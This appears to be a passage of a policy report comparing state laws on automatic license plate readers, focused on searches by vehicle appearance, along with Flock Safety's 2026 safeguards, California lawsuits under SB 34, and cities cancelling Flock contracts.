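| California | Those that read plates | Anything collected through the system | None in general |
| Washington | Those that read plates | All data, including "automobile characteristics" | 21 days |
| Virginia | Those that read plates, vehicles or both | Images and characteristics of vehicles | 21 days |
| North Carolina | Those that read plates | "Captured plate data" in some places, any "data obtained" in others | 90 days |

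California's law, SB 34, took effect in 2016. *Civil Code section 1798.90.5* describes the regulated system as a searchable database built by cameras and software that convert "images of registration plates and the characters they contain" into data. It defines ALPR information as anything collected through such a system, so photographs and vehicle attributes count as long as the system also reads plates.

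SB 34 applies to companies and associations as well as police. It requires each operator to write a policy setting out its own purposes and storage period, rather than listing permitted purposes for all of them. The California Highway Patrol has a fixed limit of 60 days for keeping license plate data, or longer for evidence and felony investigations, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1463* (2023).

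The Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026), which took effect on March 30, 2026, also regulates only systems that read plates. But it covers all the data they collect and specifically mentions photographs and "automobile characteristics". Police may search by plate number or vehicle characteristics if an officer decides these are relevant to an investigation. The vehicle must be stolen, linked to a missing or endangered person, registered to someone wanted on a felony or gross misdemeanor warrant, or involved in a felony or gross misdemeanor. No judge or supervisor has to approve the search beforehand.

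Washington police also need a warrant to obtain privately held plate reader data, so they can't simply ask a homeowners' association for its photographs of every car of a certain color. Flock Safety's *What Does Washington Senate Bill 6002 Mean for ALPR Use in Washington?* (2026) calls the law one of the strictest in the country but says agencies can still use plate readers for most criminal investigations.

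Virginia is the only one of the four states whose definition doesn't depend on plates. The Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* (2025) covers systems that convert images of "license plates, vehicles, or a combination of both" into data. Its definition of a query allows an officer to search by a full or partial plate, "any identifying characteristics of a vehicle", a place or a time. Police may run a query when they reasonably suspect a crime, are investigating human trafficking, or are looking for a missing or endangered person. They may let other Virginia agencies search the data but may not share it with federal or out-of-state databases.

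North Carolina's statute is the hardest to apply. The General Assembly's *Automatic License Plate Reader Systems* limits storage of "captured plate data" to 90 days but never defines that phrase. Elsewhere it refers to "data obtained" by the system, which sounds broader. Police may use that data only for law enforcement purposes, such as criminal investigations, felony warrants, missing people and stolen vehicles, and not to enforce traffic laws.

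Senate Bill 257, the state budget that the governor signed on July 7, 2026, probably doesn't change these definitions. It makes the highway pilot permanent and requires an annual report from the State Bureau of Investigation, according to the UNC School of Government's *Things You Might Have Missed in the Budget* (2026). The provision began in another bill, HB 206. The school's *DPS/Other Changes* (2026) summarizes that draft's rules on where cameras may go, who moves them for utility work and how agencies share information, but doesn't mention vehicles' appearance. According to Carscoops, the Bureau may act on behalf of federal, state and local police, and the state maintains about 80% of North Carolina's road miles.

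### Three test cases

The next table shows how each law applies to a read that includes both a plate and the car's attributes, a read of a car with no legible plate, and a search of an ordinary plate-read database by a car's appearance.

| State | Plate and attributes | No legible plate | Search by appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Clearly covered | Probably covered | Clearly covered |
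| Washington | Clearly covered | Clearly covered | Clearly covered, and allowed for the listed purposes |
| Virginia | Clearly covered | Clearly covered | Clearly covered, and allowed for the listed purposes |
| North Carolina | Covered, but the storage limit for attributes is open | Limits on use apply; the storage limit is open | Limits on use apply |

In California, an operator could argue that a record with no plate text doesn't result from reading plates. The argument is weak because the law treats the whole database as the system, and the record came from the same cameras and software as every other entry.

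The question is more open in North Carolina. If a camera photographs a gray van with no plate, a police department could argue that the photograph contains no "captured plate data" and that the department may therefore keep it indefinitely. But the statute also lists when police may keep "data obtained by an automatic license plate reader" for more than 90 days, and those exceptions would be pointless if the limit didn't apply to such data. If the department won the argument, it could no longer rely on the rule that makes these records confidential to refuse a public records request for the photograph, because that rule also uses the phrase "captured plate data."

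The clearest gap is for cameras that don't read plates at all. A network that recorded only make, color, racks and stickers would fall outside the definitions in California, Washington and North Carolina. Flock's plate readers do read plates, but the company also offers Vehicle Signature search on its video cameras. California's law regulates the database, so it probably covers a video camera that feeds the same searchable database as the plate readers, but probably not a separate video system that never converts a plate into text. In Washington, footage from dashboard and body cameras counts as plate reader data once police make it searchable by "vehicle", but the law has no similar rule for fixed video cameras.

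Other states' definitions vary just as much. Oregon's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1516* (2026) counts a match on either a plate or "other vehicle characteristics" as an alert. Minnesota's law is older and potentially much stricter. According to a Minnesota Legislature bill that quotes it, plate readers may collect only the date, time and location of vehicles and pictures of plates, vehicles and their surroundings. A picture of a roof rack is therefore legal, but it's less clear whether the stored label "roof rack: yes" is a new kind of data or only a description of the picture. If it is new data, Flock's vehicle signature might be illegal in Minnesota.

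#### Rules that assume a plate

Some rules work differently, or don't work at all, when there is no plate. In North Carolina, an agency that wants to keep data for more than 90 days can file a sworn preservation request, but the request must name "the particular license plate". Police looking for the gray van have no plate to name, so they would need a search warrant. No other rule in the four statutes is so much stricter for a car without a plate. This looks like a drafting mistake, because nothing suggests that legislators wanted to protect drivers who remove their plates.

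In both Washington and Virginia, an alert alone isn't enough reason to stop a car. A Washington officer must either develop independent suspicion or check that the car's plate matches the image and that its number is in a listed database. If the alert was for a description, there may be no plate to check, in which case the officer needs independent suspicion.

Virginia lets the officer confirm either the plate or the "identifying characteristics." This check is almost useless for an alert based on a description, because if the system reports a red hatchback, the officer only has to see a red hatchback. In San Diego, the detective recognized the wrong Alfa Romeo by its red paint and tinted windows, which might well have satisfied Virginia's rule. The Fourth Amendment would still apply to the stop, and a court could exclude the evidence if the officer relied on so little.

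#### Searches by movement and by sticker

Virginia's definition of a query clearly covers a multi-geo search, because an officer can enter places and times alone. Washington's law allows police to compare reads with official databases, or with plate numbers or vehicle characteristics that someone has entered, and prohibits any use it doesn't allow. An officer looking for a car seen near three burglaries, with no suspect, hasn't entered a plate number or vehicle characteristics. Police could argue that the plates recorded near the first burglary count as the numbers entered for the second, but a defense lawyer would have a good argument that the legislature never authorized this kind of search.

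Both states restrict searches for political stickers. Virginia prohibits tracking people "on the basis of the content of lawfully protected speech", and prosecutors can't use evidence from a search that breaks the rule. Washington prohibits using plate readers to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects. Listing every truck with a Trump flag would probably break both laws, but using the flag to find a truck that a witness saw leaving a hit-and-run probably wouldn't.

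North Carolina's statute has no such rule, so it depends on local policies. Of the 32 agencies in the state's pilot, only Asheville and Raleigh had policies that addressed misuse of this kind, according to Randolph Hub's *NC lawmakers use budget to make license plate camera pilot program permanent* (2026). Asheville tells officers to "attempt to avoid" watching people who attend protests, rallies or worship. Raleigh's officers may not single people out only for belonging to a legally protected group, such as a race or a religion, but the rule doesn't cover political opinion. Misusing the system is a crime in North Carolina, but Randolph Hub points out that the law provides no way to enforce its rules.

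#### What the logs must contain

Washington and Virginia require agencies to log what an officer entered in each search, whether a plate number or something else, and to keep the log for two years. They also require a case or call number and the purpose of the search. This partly addresses the problem of an officer using a description to track someone, because a supervisor can read the description.

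Washington's rules could make searches without a plate more visible to the public than plate searches. An agency that releases its search log must partly redact "unique identifiers", which clearly include plate numbers but probably not a description like "white pickup with a union decal". Residents could then read the whole description. Virginia exempts its logs from public records requests.

Neither Virginia nor Washington requires agencies to report how many searches they ran without a plate. Virginia agencies must report their total number of queries and the reasons for them, and Washington agencies must report how many searches produced results. Counting searches by appearance separately in these reports would take little effort, because the logs already contain the search terms.

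### Lawsuits in California

SB 34 lets people sue over violations that harm them, and recent cases concern what counts as harm. *Bartholomew v. Parking Concepts* involved a parking company that had no plate reader policy. In February 2026, a state appeals court held that this was enough to count as harm, even without a data breach or misuse, according to the *ALPR Policy Compliance Guide*, which the parking equipment vendor Parking BOXX wrote for its customers. The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision in May.

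The law provides for at least $2,500 in damages per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 10,000 drivers who used a garage, the operator would owe at least $25 million. In *Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR) Technology*, Lazzarotti (2026) suggests that *Bartholomew* may have made a new line of privacy suits possible.

In another case, a California appeals court ruled in favor of businesses. Coblentz's *California Court Clarifies Standing Under the State's ALPR Law* (2026), a law firm's summary from July, explains that the court required more than a bare violation of the statute. The court noted that the legislature's examples of harm were unauthorized access or use and a breach of security. The two decisions seem to conflict, unless having no policy is a worse violation than the one in the second case.

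As these summaries describe them, neither case depended on what kind of data the cameras stored. The parking company's failure to write a policy would have been the same if its cameras had recorded only plates. The narrower view of harm doesn't depend on plates either. An officer's search for an ex-girlfriend's green Bronco by its color and rack would be as unauthorized as a search by its plate number, though harder to prove.

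SB 34 applies to any person, including a corporation, that operates or uses the database. Plaintiffs suing Flock itself would have to show that running the servers and software makes it an operator or user, and not just a supplier to the cities. Flock says its customers own the data and control who can search it.

### Flock's rules since August 2026

Flock's website gives both 30 days and seven days as its standard retention period, and both are still in use. Chief executive Garrett Langley announced the seven-day period on August 13. Existing customers keep the periods they already have, according to Langley (2026) in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*. Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026) states that the seven-day default applies only to new law enforcement customers. Shops and homeowners'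 associations keep their existing terms.

Most of Flock's cameras belonged to existing customers in August, so the change may have had little immediate effect. In a town that kept its 30-day period, a multi-geo search could still find a burglar who strikes every two weeks. Switching to seven days would also make some of Flock's tools less useful, including the OS Investigate prompt that looks back over 14 days of traffic.

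Langley chose seven days because, he writes, more than 90 percent of "searches without a full plate" take place within a week. News coverage applied the figure to searches in general. By Langley's figure, the shorter period would affect fewer than one in ten searches by appearance. It may do more to limit searches of a known car's history, since police often want to look further back in those, but Langley gives no figure for such searches.

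Evidence Mode, which preserves data for active investigations, could matter more for searches by appearance than for searches by plate. The ACLU of Maine approves of it if police preserve only results that may be evidence in a specific case. If the feature preserves every result, it could keep the data indefinitely. A search that returned 19 red hatchbacks would preserve the records of at least 18 drivers who had nothing to do with the crime. Flock could solve this by making officers choose which photographs to preserve.

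#### Tools that police must adopt

Langley also announced that several optional safeguards will become mandatory for law enforcement customers by the end of 2026:

- Audit Assistance, the feature that scans searches for abnormal activity. More than a third of customers had already turned it on.
- An automatic lockout, which suspends a user whose activity looks abnormal until an administrator reviews it.
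- A case code for every search. Officers can skip it in an emergency, but the system then flags the search for review.

The case code provides much of what Stanley of the ACLU asked for. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that the code must come from the department's own records system. Langley doesn't say whether Flock's software will check that the code belongs to a real case.

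Cities can also choose which offenses outside agencies may use their cameras to investigate. A city could allow searches for stolen cars and missing people but not for immigration enforcement. In California, Flock Safety had already blocked search terms related to immigration and reproductive healthcare in July 2025, and it has required officers to select an offense type for every search since December 2025.

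None of these August rules treats a search by appearance differently from a search by plate. Flock's only special rules for descriptions warn about or block certain FreeForm phrases.

#### Who enforces the rules

Critics object that Flock leaves most of the enforcement to its customers. Security Management, a trade magazine, notes that many of the changes will work only if customers enforce them. The Institute for Justice (2026) calls them "window dressing", because police departments still choose their own retention periods and audit their own officers, often with too few staff. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) objects more broadly that companies shouldn't decide how much privacy people get.

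The objection is strongest against the seven-day period, because any department can decline it. It is weaker against the lockout, because Flock's software suspends the user before anyone in the department has to act. But an administrator in the same department then decides whether to restore access, so the lockout offers little protection if the police chief is the one misusing the system, as in Braselton, Georgia.

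Audits work when departments take them seriously. Rankin and Lauer report that in August, Savannah's police department fired six employees, four of them officers, over misuse it discovered through Flock's audit feature, which was then still voluntary. They also quote Chuck Wexler, who heads a policing research group and thinks a balance between privacy and crime prevention is "more likely to come from department policy than company changes". Wexler may be right about well-run departments, but a statute like Virginia's also applies to badly run ones. Police in Virginia commit a crime if they deliberately search for an unauthorized purpose, whichever vendor they use.

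### Cities that have ended their contracts

Cities can also stop using Flock altogether. Secure Justice, an Oakland group that opposes surveillance, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped the company from 2021 through late August 2026. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that 90 of them ended their contracts in August. If Fortune's figure of more than 5,000 communities covers roughly the same kind of customer, Flock had lost about 4 percent of them.

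A tracker run by the activist group DeFlock gives a much lower count. In mid-August, it listed just over 50 agencies or jurisdictions since January, even though it included some that had only suspended or rejected a contract, according to Rankin and Lauer. Many cancellations may have come in the second half of August, or the tracker may have missed some.

Some of the departures may be temporary. Los Angeles police let their contract expire in July while they negotiated for more data protection, according to Police1's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* (2026). DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026), however, reported on November 17 that San Diego's city council had voted unanimously to shut off its Flock cameras. The vote came about a year after police there arrested three men over the wrong red Alfa Romeo.

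A city can drop Flock and keep using plate readers. DeFlock The USA's *Fresno Keeps License Plate Cameras, Switches Vendors* (2026) reported on December 4 that Fresno's council had voted, on one condition, to continue with a new company. SB 34 will apply to the new cameras if they read plates, but Flock's rules on case codes and lockouts won't.
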